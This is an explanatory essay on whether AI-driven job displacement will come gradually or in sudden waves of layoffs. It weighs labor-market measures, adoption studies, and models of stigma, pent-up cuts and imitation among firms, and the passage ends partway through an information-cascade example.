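# Will AI job losses come gradually or in sudden waves of layoffs?

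## What the question is and how job losses are counted

Displacement is the loss of human jobs because artificial intelligence (AI) does the work, whether the employer dismisses people, leaves vacancies unfilled or goes out of business. Most of the public argument is about how much displacement to expect. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* compares forecasts from both ends of a very wide range. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust. Timing is a separate question, because the same number of jobs could be lost gradually over fifteen years or suddenly in a few quarters. A government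 that had prepared for gradual losses would struggle to cope with sudden ones.

The timing of AI job losses depends on when managers decide to cut jobs, as well as on how fast AI improves. A manager weighs the wages saved against the severance pay, the work of reorganizing, the risk that the system fails, and the reaction of the remaining staff. Each manager therefore has a switching point, the level of AI ability at which cutting starts to look worthwhile. Suppose AI ability, a, rises at a constant rate g, and let F(a) be the share of managers whose switching point is at or below a. The share who have cut jobs is then F(a), and new cuts arrive at the rate g × f(a), where f is the density of switching points around a. Because g is constant, the pace of cuts changes only when f(a) does. Steady progress in AI therefore produces gradual cuts if the switching points are spread out, and a sudden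 burst if many are close together. The switching points can also move, for instance when a recession makes every manager readier to cut, or when managers imitate one another.

AI capabilities, adoption by firms and employment can change at different speeds. The technology has improved quickly. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, reports results on GDPval, an OpenAI test made up of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, which took professionals an average of seven hours each. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, as good as or better than a human professional's 83% of the time. Adoption can take longer, because a firm has to rebuild its routines around a new tool before the tool saves much labor. Electricity took decades to pay off because businesses first had to redesign their buildings and processes, according to Transformer.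 Employment can grow even while AI improves and more firms adopt it. US employers added about 86,000 jobs a month over the first ten months of 2026, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), which attributes part of the economy's growth to a boom in AI investment.

Employment figures can stay steady when AI cannot yet do the work, when it can but firms have not adopted it, or when firms have adopted it but have not yet cut any jobs. Only in the last case have postponed job cuts built up.

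### How a job disappears

A layoff is a dismissal for business reasons, not because of the worker's conduct. Attrition means shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave. A firm can also hire fewer people than it otherwise would have, for example by skipping a year's intake of graduates, or it can go out of business, which ends all its jobs.

Attrition alone can shrink a firm substantially. If 12% of a firm's 1,000 employees leave in a year and it replaces none of them, it ends the year with about 880 employees without dismissing anyone. At the same rate, it has about 775 after two years and 680 after three. A rate of 12% is not high. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that 2.1% of employees across the US economy quit in October 2026, which comes to roughly 25% a year. The example does somewhat overstate what attrition can do, because the people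 who leave are not always the ones whose work AI can do. People also quit when other employers are hiring, so fewer would leave if many firms stopped replacing leavers at once.

A company can make large job cuts through ordinary turnover. In November 2026 the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) said it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs, including contractors, by 2030 as it automates its supply chain, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). Trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026) reports that the affected units employ 52,000 people in 35 countries. At the turnover rate of the firm in the example, not replacing people who leave would shrink the workforce by 40% in four years, so P&G could in principle reach its target without layoffs.

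The public mostly sees layoffs, and among layoffs mostly the big ones at well-known companies. It sees closures too, but a firm that loses its customers to an AI-based rival looks much like any other failed firm. Attrition and skipped hiring have no date and usually no press release. Employers do talk about them privately: Transformer quotes the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's collection of reports from business contacts, in which many said that even modest use of AI would let them leave some jobs unfilled or pass over a class of entry-level recruits. The people who lose by this are largely those who would have got the jobs. Tawil cites a Stanford study of November 2025 that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no such change among older workers. (Other researchers dispute how much AI has affected the labor market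 so far.)

### What each measure catches and misses

Measures of the job market can move in different directions without contradicting each other, because they count different things. This happened in early December 2026. On December 3, new weekly claims for unemployment benefits were reported at 181,000, the fewest since 1969 (ABC News, *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969*, 2026). The same day, a widely quoted count of announced job cuts showed a 71% rise in a month. On December 4, the government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but that unemployment had still fallen to 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) called the labor market confusing.

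The fullest record of how people leave jobs is the monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which samples about 21,000 workplaces. In September 2026 it put hires at 5.4 million, quits at 3.4 million, and layoffs and discharges at 1.6 million, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). In October layoffs and discharges were 1% of employment, which Irwin describes as near historic lows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* defines "layoffs and discharges" to include closures and downsizing, but also firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs, so an extra 50,000 layoffs a month because of AI would raise the total by only about 3%. Retirements are counted under "other separations", so the survey would largely miss an employer's early retirement program. Agency and contract workers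 are counted at the agency, not at the firm where they work. New workplaces take about a year to enter the sample, and until then the Bureau estimates their hiring and separations with a model based partly on past patterns. If AI-based firms with few employees are taking business from older ones, the survey will be late in measuring the new firms. The survey also doesn't separate quits after which the employer fills the job from quits after which it leaves the job open, so attrition shows up only indirectly, as hires that fall short of separations.

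Unemployment claims are published weekly, so they show changes much sooner. They too were calm in late 2026. *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026) reports a four-week average of 194,000 on November 28, below the range of about 200,000 to 240,000 in which it had mostly moved since 2022. But claims do not measure layoffs. *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2022) points out that the share of eligible people who claim is well below 100% and changes over the business cycle. Claims also miss graduates who never get a first job, because they have no lost job to claim for.

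The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' written notice of a plant closing or mass layoff that affects at least 50 people at one site, with exceptions for such things as unforeseeable business circumstances, according to the Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*. Krolikowski and Lunsford gathered about 75,000 of these notices from 33 states and found that a rise in the number of workers under notice predicts a rise in unemployment claims, most strongly over the following two months. The notices are therefore the nearest thing to an early warning, but they account for only about 1.5% of private-sector layoffs and discharges, partly because a layoff of 50 to 499 people counts only if it affects at least a third of the workforce. The firm of 1,000 in the example could dismiss 300 people at once without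 giving any notice under the federal act, though some states are stricter. The notices can also fail to give advance warning when employers are themselves surprised, as in 2020 and 2021, when the great majority came about zero days ahead. An employer replacing staff with AI would find it harder to claim it was surprised, so the notices might give more warning in an AI wave than they did in the pandemic.

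Newspapers most often quote the monthly count of announced job cuts from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives 75,321 for November 2026, up from 43,994 in October. Of the five measures, only this one records employers' stated reasons, so it is the only source of figures such as the 28% of November's cuts that companies attributed to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). However, the count covers plans, and only a small part of the labor market. Even November's total is under 5% of the layoffs and discharges in a typical month. According to CME Group's *US: Challenger Job-Cut Report*, the count also does not separate imminent cuts from distant ones or layoffs from attrition, omits jobs cut in small batches, and is not seasonally adjusted.

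P&G's plan shows how much this can matter. Announced cuts in Ohio, the company's home state, rose from 1,380 in November of last year to 15,790 this November, and the upper end of P&G's plan, 30% of 52,000 jobs, is 15,600. Challenger most likely counted the whole plan, at its upper end, in a single month. If so, about half of the 71% jump came from one company's plans for the next four years. Comparisons between years need similar care. Announced cuts through November were 41% lower in 2026 than in 2025, but more than half of that difference came from a fall in government cuts. The 2025 total included 289,363 federal workers by September alone, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025).

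Payroll data count the people in work, and the monthly change in that count is the difference between millions of hires and millions of separations. The count reflects attrition, skipped hiring and closures as well as layoffs, but it can hide losses in one field behind gains in another. If customer service loses 50,000 jobs and hospitals add 60,000, the total still rises. Individual payroll records that include each worker's age and occupation, like those used in the Stanford study, can show such shifts, but they do not show why an employer stopped hiring.

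### What would count as a wave

A wave is a rise in layoffs across many firms within a few quarters that is much steeper than the improvement in AI. Any numerical test for a wave will be partly arbitrary, but a workable one might use the industries with the most work that AI could do, such as finance, insurance and professional services. A wave has occurred if their JOLTS rate of layoffs and discharges, averaged over two quarters, is at least 50% above its average for the previous two years, and if the rise appears in most of these industries and not only at a handful of large employers. For the economy as a whole, a 50% increase would raise layoffs and discharges from 1.6 million a month to 2.4 million.

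Comparing layoffs with the technology is harder because layoffs and AI test scores have no common unit, so it is more practical to compare each with its own past. To count as sudden relative to the technology, layoffs must break sharply from their trend while AI ability stays roughly on its own. If a large jump in ability came first and layoffs rose in proportion, the jump would explain the layoffs.

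This definition excludes layoffs at a single company, however large. Krolikowski and Lunsford record that United Airlines filed two WARN notices on January 1, 2003, covering almost 20,000 workers in the Chicago area, but those notices alone would not make a wave. The definition also excludes displacement through attrition, so the firm that shrank from 1,000 to 680 workers in three years would not count toward a wave. Because layoffs were so rare in late 2026, part of any rise from that level could be a return to normal. The definition does not specify a cause, so a wave could come from a recession or from imitation among firms.

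### Four positions and where they part

The first position is that job losses will be gradual, because firms adopt AI slowly and can shrink through attrition and reduced hiring. The second is that employers avoid layoffs at first because they damage reputation and morale, then make them at about the same time once enough other employers have. The third is that firms put off the cuts that AI makes possible until a recession forces them to act or gives them an excuse. The fourth is that firms built around AI will undercut firms that employ many people, which will then have to cut jobs quickly or fail.

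The positions disagree first about how reluctant managers are to fire people. If managers cut jobs as soon as it is profitable, there is no backlog of delayed layoffs to release, and the second and third positions both depend on one. The gradual view is compatible with considerable reluctance, because managers can reduce staff through attrition without dismissing anyone. The competition view is too, because reluctance may only determine which firms go under.

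Whether firms copy each other matters most to the second position. A recession can make many firms cut jobs in the same quarter even if none of them is watching the others, and in total job losses this would look very much like imitation. Telling the two apart requires evidence about which firms cut first, which others knew about those cuts, and whether the firms that followed had the same problems themselves.

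The remaining dispute is about the technology. Most jobs consist of several tasks. If AI takes over the tasks one at a time and each one saves some labor, employers may need fewer staff with each step. But suppose a job has ten tasks, AI can do nine, and the tenth needs a person who understands the other nine. The employer may keep nearly everyone until AI can do the tenth, and then need almost nobody. If many jobs reached that point at about the same time, losses could be abrupt even if managers were not reluctant to lay people off and paid no attention to one another.

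## The case that displacement will be gradual

People who expect gradual displacement usually accept that AI is improving fast, but they argue that employers set the pace of job losses and change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that draws on the slow spread of earlier technologies. In slides for the essay, Narayanan describes four stages: new methods such as large language models, products such as AI code editors, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation, when people and organizations change how they work. On this view, most of the economic effect comes only with adaptation. *AGI is not a milestone*, from AI Snake Oil, the newsletter the two wrote at the time, extends the argument to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. They argue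 that even AI this capable would not bring sudden mass joblessness, because "diffusion takes decades".

### Why adoption takes time

Steam power and electricity both paid off slowly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, as the IMF (2025) recounts. Steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy, and firms had to move workers into factories to benefit. The large gains from electricity came when entrepreneurs designed factories with new layouts and assembly lines, according to the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee in *Mass Layoffs Are Scary, but Probably Not a Sign of the A.I. Apocalypse* (Scheiber, New York Times, 2025).

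A new company has no existing staff or routines to work around. In the same article, the MIT economist Mert Demirer predicts that widespread adoption of AI will happen at new firms, because a small production process is easier to change. Established firms may also have a reason to hold back even when the tools work. A law firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when AI shortens the job, whereas Eudia Counsel, a law firm built around AI, is trying to show that one person can do the work of ten. If jobs disappear because clients move from established firms to new ones, the pace of job losses depends on how quickly clients move. The case for gradual displacement rests on the assumption that this will take years, which is not guaranteed, and the argument that competition will make job losses abrupt is based on the same new firms.

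Many firms have already adopted AI without changing much. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that 78% of US firms use it, but that executives have seen little effect on productivity or employment so far. The Census Bureau puts adoption at only about 20%, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. Much of the gap is because large firms are more likely to adopt AI and the Census figure counts every firm equally. Only 5% of firms in the Census data report any effect on employment, with as many gains as losses. Executives in the Atlanta Fed survey expected AI to lower headcount by 1.2% over three years, but their forecast is weak evidence against a wave of layoffs, because a manager who will cut jobs only after others do may not foresee cutting any.

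Software engineering is a hard test for the gradual view, since AI is especially good at it and few regulations slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. AI has mostly sped up the building. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They also cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers is still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

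Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that even instant, perfect coding would change little, because people would still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for it. But a firm may need fewer people to do that. If one engineer can answer for what five used to produce, all five keep their jobs only if customers want five times as much software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to grow a lot as software gets cheaper, as it has throughout the history of programming. Demand for food did not grow that way, because people can eat only so much, so machines destroyed most farming jobs.

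### Whether AI takes over work smoothly

The gradual view also holds that AI takes over work piece by piece. The broadest evidence comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study by the research group MIT FutureTech. In what they call a crashing wave, AI goes in a short time from nearly always failing at a narrow band of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at almost everything at once. (Both terms describe what AI can do, so a crashing wave in this sense is not a wave of layoffs.)

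Mertens and colleagues gave 41 language models about 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from a government catalog of occupations, and experienced workers rated the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. The average success rate was 60%, and making a task ten times as long lowered it by only about 6.6 percentage points. If the rate had fallen steeply, each model would have had a sharp limit on task length, and a better model would have moved that limit past a whole range of tasks. Newer models also improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models went from 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, they will succeed at most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

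METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found a slope about four times as steep on software and research tasks, so progress may be more abrupt in some technical work. The MIT tasks also left out some of what makes office work difficult. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and no model had to open files or go back and forth with colleagues. Such complications probably affect long tasks most, so leaving them out may partly explain why the MIT slope was so flat.

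Even a smooth rise in AI's ability can cause a sudden fall in the labor a firm needs. Demirer, who expects new firms to lead adoption, also co-wrote *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), which models how this happens. The paper treats production as a sequence of steps. If AI does one step, a person has to check the result, but if it does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one.

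If a job has five steps that each take a person an hour, and checking any AI output also takes an hour, giving AI a single step saves no time. Giving it all five replaces five hours of work with one hour of checking, but every step has to succeed, and each failure means another attempt and another check. If AI succeeds at each step with probability p, the expected time is 1/p⁵ hours. Until p reaches about 0.69, giving AI any number of consecutive steps saves no time. Giving it the whole job takes about 3.1 hours at 0.8 and about 1.7 at 0.9, so the labor required falls by two-thirds as p rises from 0.69 to 0.9. Mertens and colleagues measured gains of roughly 8 to 10 points a year, and at that pace the drop would take between two and three years.

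There are already signs of this pattern. Demirer and colleagues find that AI tends to do consecutive steps in a workflow, and that firms are more likely to give it a particular kind of step when it also does the neighboring ones. But workflows differ in how many steps they have and how hard the results are to check, so firms will reach their thresholds at different times. Sudden drops in thousands of separate workflows could add up to a smooth decline across the economy. The overall decline would be abrupt only if many of the thresholds were close together, and neither study measures how close they are.

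### Losses through hiring

Job losses could be gradual even if AI quickly reduces the need for labor. Managers who hate firing people might keep surplus workers until something triggers a wave of layoffs, but they can also stop hiring and let the workforce shrink as people leave. The more they dread layoffs, the more jobs will disappear this way, month by month, without a backlog of surplus workers.

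Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, separates two routes to displacement: firms can fill openings with AI or replace current employees with it. The simulated labor market has 300 people and 25 firms, each starting with eight positions. From period 40 on, AI systems compete with people for jobs. People have trouble finding openings, while each AI applies to five firms a period, and firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough. A firm replaces an employee with AI if the wages it would save over 12 periods exceed the cost of firing. With a human wage of 1 and an AI cost of 0.7, the saving is 3.6, so firms dismiss people when firing costs 2 but not when it costs 8, which Fofanah treats as a ban on dismissals.

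Fofanah ran each version 30 times and compared it with the same market without AI. With dismissals allowed, AI reduced the number of people employed by 12.2 on average (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 13.9). With dismissals banned, the loss was 5.0 (3.9 to 6.1), all of it because firms hired fewer people. The largest loss, 27.7 jobs, came when AI cost as much as a person. Firms then had no reason to dismiss anyone, but they expanded less and filled many of the remaining openings with AI.

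This simple simulation can show that jobs could be lost despite a ban on dismissals, but not how many would be lost in a real economy. Running it 30 times averages out chance but does not make its rules more realistic. Wages never adjust, and about 32% of the simulated people are unemployed after AI arrives, far more than in the real US labor market. When Fofanah made demand much more responsive to price, the effect on unemployment nearly vanished. The simulation also reveals little about timing. Unemployment jumps immediately because AI becomes available to every firm in the same period, and layoffs cannot spread by imitation because firms do not respond to layoffs elsewhere.

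The result also partly supports the wave view. The ban preserved 7.2 jobs that firms would have cut if firing had been cheaper. If the cost of firing later fell, for instance because layoffs had become common, many of those jobs would be at risk at the same time, though Fofanah did not test this. In the simulation, reduced hiring shrinks the backlog but does not eliminate it.

### What payrolls show

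Payroll records also show employment falling through reduced hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same Stanford researchers reported a 16% relative decline in 2025, using a shorter run of data and a more complex measure. The gap came from reduced hiring. Young people in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, by at least as much as those in the least exposed jobs.

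The timing also fits the gradual view. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it had grown by about 0.5 points a month until then. Over the next eleven months it grew by about 0.4 points a month. The losses did not accelerate, even though AI improved a great deal during those months.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, but before ChatGPT's release. Other researchers blame remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted separately for interest rates and remote work, their estimate changed little. However, their measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses pre-2020 data and may not suit office work. But adjusting for education halved the employment gap between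 the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 points to 9.

National data raise a further doubt, because from 2022 to 2024 the same gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, so employers in those industries have probably cut back on young workers, but AI may be only one of the reasons. Whatever the cause, the ADP records show that employers can shrink a group of jobs by a tenth without dismissing more people.

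Older workers are a better test for a backlog. Employers that already had too many experienced workers would have little reason to hire more. Yet employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10% over the same period. This does not rule out a backlog, because the sample includes only firms that stayed in business, and some of them may be keeping surplus workers while others expand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention a California study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates. Even so, a large hidden surplus by mid-2026 is hard to reconcile with that much growth.

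Firms that spend heavily on AI have also grown. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked AI purchases to workforce records at 21,559 US firms and compared adopters with firms that spent at a similar rate but adopted later. Over the two years after adoption, the top third of adopters by AI spending per employee had 10.2% more staff than the comparison firms, and 12% more entry-level staff. The other adopters showed no clear change.

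This finding is less reassuring than it sounds. Adopters were already growing faster than other firms, and the gains were concentrated in the information industry. The heavy spenders spent an average of only $33.67 per employee a month on AI in their first three months, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. That may buy a tool for each employee, but it is far too little to show what happens when a firm uses AI in place of employees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI layoff announcements are a poor proxy for AI's impact on jobs* points out that an adopter can also grow by taking business from a rival that then has to downsize.

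### How fast attrition can absorb the losses

The weakest point in the gradual case is that a firm that stops hiring can avoid layoffs only while its need for labor falls no faster than people leave. The firm in the earlier example has 1,000 employees and loses 12% of them a year. It can keep hiring a little if AI reduces its need for labor by 8% a year, but if the need falls by 20% a year, surplus workers accumulate even if the firm hires nobody.

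| After | Workers needed | Staff if 12% leave a year | Surplus | Staff if 8% leave a year | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 800 | 880 | 80 | 920 | 120 |
| 2 years | 640 | 774 | 134 | 846 | 206 |
| 3 years | 512 | 681 | 169 | 779 | 267 |

After three years, a quarter of staff are surplus at the higher attrition rate and about a third at the lower one. The lower rate matters because attrition slows when many firms rely on it at once. Separation rates in the ADP records have fallen since 2022 across ages and levels of AI exposure.

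So far AI seems to have reduced the need for labor much more slowly than 12% a year. The Federal Reserve economists estimated a reduction of three points for software engineers, an occupation that was still growing, and the executives in the Atlanta survey expected less than half a point. Ordinary turnover could absorb losses several times that size, but not the change in the five-step job, where the need for labor falls by more than 30% a year once AI passes the threshold. Unless its sales grew very quickly, a firm with many such jobs would soon have more workers than it needed and would have to either keep paying them or lay them off.

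## The case that stigma delays layoffs and imitation then releases them

In a slump, firms often keep more workers than their current output needs, which economists call labor hoarding. They expect orders to recover and want to avoid the expense of hiring and training again. That motive doesn't apply to jobs AI has taken over, since the firm won't need those workers later. But it may still keep them to avoid the stigma of a layoff, which could damage the reputation of the firm or its managers, lower morale, hurt recruiting or sales, or leave managers feeling guilty.

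Suppose AI could replace 100 people at a firm and save it $10 million, but the firm expects a layoff to cost it $15 million in lost customers, bad publicity and the departure of good staff, so it keeps them. As AI gets cheaper, the savings grow at this firm and others, until at one of them they exceed the expected cost of a layoff. The first firm to cut takes most of the blame, because its layoff is news and because employees, recruits and customers can compare it with rivals that have kept their staff. By the twentieth layoff, layoffs are no longer news and many of the rivals have cut staff too. If the firm in the example now expects to lose only $9 million, it will dismiss its 100 people even if AI would still save it only $10 million, and its layoff will slightly reduce the loss that the next firm expects.

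On this account, stigma at first makes every manager more reluctant to replace workers with AI, and each layoff then makes the managers who haven't yet acted less reluctant. Layoffs would stay rare for a long time and then come close together, so having few layoffs early on would be poor evidence that AI couldn't do the work.

A prominent test came in February 2026, when Block, the payments company led by Jack Dorsey, laid off about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees and credited AI. According to Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026), Wall Street's approval gave other chief executives "permission, or even an incentive" to consider the same. Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year (Fortune, 2026). Eight months into that year, layoffs across the US economy were still near historic lows.

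Investors' reaction to Block's layoffs also counts against the argument. Block's shares rose by as much as 25%, and if investors reward the first firm to cut, managers have less reason to wait for others to go first. But Block may be a special case, since its shares had lost 76% of their value in five years and investors wanted a change. Staff and customers may also be less forgiving than investors.

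Stigma can delay only the layoffs that attrition hasn't made unnecessary. Klarna, another payments company, went from about 5,000 employees to about 3,800 in the year to August 2024, largely through attrition, according to American Banker's *Is Block the first domino for AI-spurred layoffs?*. The remaining layoffs could still do a lot of damage when they come. In Fofanah's simulation, firms that were free to dismiss people dismissed about 22 per run. Only about four of those workers were still out of work at the end, but the layoffs reduced human employment by more than that, because the dismissed workers competed for openings with AI systems, which applied several times as often and won many of the jobs.

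The idea that layoffs spread from firm to firm is older than AI job cuts. De Witte (2022), in *Why “Copycat” Layoffs Won’t Help Tech Companies*, interviewed Jeffrey Pfeffer, a Stanford professor of organizational behavior, about that year's technology layoffs, estimated at more than 120,000. Pfeffer attributed them to "social contagion". He said Meta had probably hired too many people, but it had plenty of money and was cutting jobs because other companies were. Some managers had told him that they knew layoffs were harmful but that their boards were asking why they weren't making any. In an opinion piece for The Information, he wrote that nearly all the companies were still making money, so their layoffs were a choice.

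However, a profitable firm can have good reasons to cut jobs, and in 2022 technology firms shared several. Pfeffer grants that they had been overvalued and that a recession in the industry was possible. His example from 2001 is similarly ambiguous. Every airline except Southwest laid people off after the September 11 attacks, but they had all just suffered the same shock. Southwest's experience does show that airlines had some choice, and Southwest had gained market share by the end of the year.

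Pfeffer also believes that layoffs usually fail to save money and that firms hire again 12 to 18 months later. The stigma argument depends on AI making layoffs save money, and on managers having held back anyway. If Pfeffer is right about how layoffs spread but AI can do the work, firms will refill far fewer of the jobs.

### Why a firm might save its layoffs for one large cut

Even a firm that ignores its rivals may put off small layoffs and then make a big one. *Employment Dynamics in a Signaling Model with Workers' Incentives* (Weingarden, 2017) explains this by what a layoff reveals to the remaining employees. They don't know how well the business is doing, as managers do, but they can see how many people it employs. High effort is worth more to them at a healthy firm, where they earn more for it and have better prospects. If they conclude that the business is in trouble, they slack off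 or look for another job.

If employees knew how business was going, the firm would trim its workforce each time business got a little worse. When they don't know, a small layoff reveals the bad news. If business is slightly too weak for employees to keep working hard once they know about it, the firm is better off keeping as many people as a healthier firm would, because the surplus wages cost it less than the lost effort would. Somewhat healthier firms must then also keep extra staff, since employees would mistake them for weak firms if they cut to the size they wanted. All the firms in this middle range employ the same number of people, so their employees can infer only that business is somewhere in the range. In equilibrium, the average firm in the range is just healthy enough for employees to keep working hard.

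Below the range, keeping the surplus workers costs the firm more than the extra effort is worth, so it stops hiding its condition and dismisses everyone it has stopped needing since the decline began. Weingarden calls this cut "pent-up". For example, suppose a firm needs 40 fewer workers each quarter and can afford to carry a surplus of up to 150. It dismisses nobody for three quarters, while the surplus grows to 120, and then cuts 160 jobs in the fourth, four times the latest drop in the number of workers it needs. In Weingarden's simulations, such cuts were often about twice as large as they would have been with fully informed employees, and more than seven times as large when the firm had started near the bottom of the range.

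Severance pay delays layoffs but also makes them smaller, because each further dismissal adds to the firm's bill. In Weingarden's model, by contrast, layoffs hurt the firm by revealing bad news, so once the news is out, the firm has no reason to keep any surplus workers.

Some managers describe layoffs this way. Weingarden quotes a human resources manager who said, "It is better to take your hit all at once." According to Quartz, Dorsey said he made one big cut at Block because repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. Records of announced layoffs from 2007 to 2012 also fit the pattern. Even though the period included a severe recession, 78% of nearly 4,000 listed US companies had no reported layoffs, and more than 10% had them in only one quarter. The average layoff affected about 7% of the company's workforce. Layoffs probably look more concentrated in these records than they were, though,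 because small ones often go unreported.

The model needs some adjustment to fit AI. Weingarden's firm hides bad news about its business, whereas AI that can do the staff's work is good for the business and bad for the staff. The effect on effort could be similar, since people who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to learn skills that only their employer values. But secrecy is harder, because employees who use AI every day may know better than their managers what it can do. Weingarden points out that a firm needs only a slightly better forecast than its employees have, which many firms could still manage. The model also treats any fall in headcount as a signal, so employees would learn as much from unfilled vacancies as from a layoff, although in practice people notice a mass layoff much sooner.

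Weingarden suggests that employees may work hard even for a weak firm in a recession, because fewer other jobs are available. Some firms could then lay off surplus workers without the rest working less hard.

None of this by itself makes different firms cut at the same time. A wave requires something that connects the firms' decisions.

### How one firm's layoff can lead to another's

According to the stigma argument, a firm draws less blame for layoffs when other firms have already made them. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how choices of this kind add up, using riots as the main example. Joining a riot gets safer as more people join, because the police are less likely to arrest any one person. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must join before that person will. For layoffs, it is the share of other firms that must cut jobs before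 a given firm will.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person, even though the crowd would be almost identical. Similarly, an industry with no layoffs may have managers nearly as ready to cut jobs as those in an industry where everyone is cutting.

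This example depends on an evenly spaced sequence of thresholds, but Granovetter found a similar jump with a bell curve. With an average threshold of 25, the number of rioters rose slowly to about six as the thresholds became more varied, then jumped to nearly 100 once their standard deviation passed about 12.2. A crowd whose thresholds are all close to 25 has nobody to start a riot, but a more varied crowd has enough people with low thresholds to start one and draw in the rest. Layoffs differ from riots because AI keeps improving. As layoffs save more money, managers need to see fewer others cut jobs before they do the same, so eventually one will cut without waiting for the others.

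The outcome can also depend on who watches whom. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers, the outcome for the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 became unreliable, and in most versions of the simulation the most common result was one rioter. Chance matters too. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, more than half of them will produce one rioter or none, often because nobody with a threshold of 0 turned up. Firms probably watch their direct competitors more than the economy as a whole, so a wave of layoffs could spread through banking and leave insurance untouched, even if managers in the two industries were equally reluctant to cut jobs.

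If blame holds firms back, the firms it would hurt least should cut jobs first. The others should follow soon after the companies their staff and customers compare them with, whether or not those companies' cuts have worked.

#### Learning from what others do

Managers may also copy other firms because they are unsure whether replacing people with AI saves money and treat those firms' decisions as evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can lead to an information cascade, a run of identical choices in which each person rationally ignores their own evidence and copies those who chose earlier. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

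In the simplest version, managers decide one after another. Replacing staff with AI is either profitable for every manager or for none, and both are equally likely at the start. Each manager runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Managers see earlier decisions but not the trial results behind them, and they toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Suppose that replacing staff does not pay. The first manager relies on a single trial, which has a 0.3 probability of being wrong, and so cuts with probability 0.3. If the first manager cuts and the second manager's trial is also wrong, the second manager cuts too. If the second trial is right, the two trials cancel out and the second manager tosses a coin. Both therefore cut with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. By the same reasoning, both keep their staff with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595.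 In the remaining 21% of cases they make different choices, so the third manager learns nothing from them and the process starts again.

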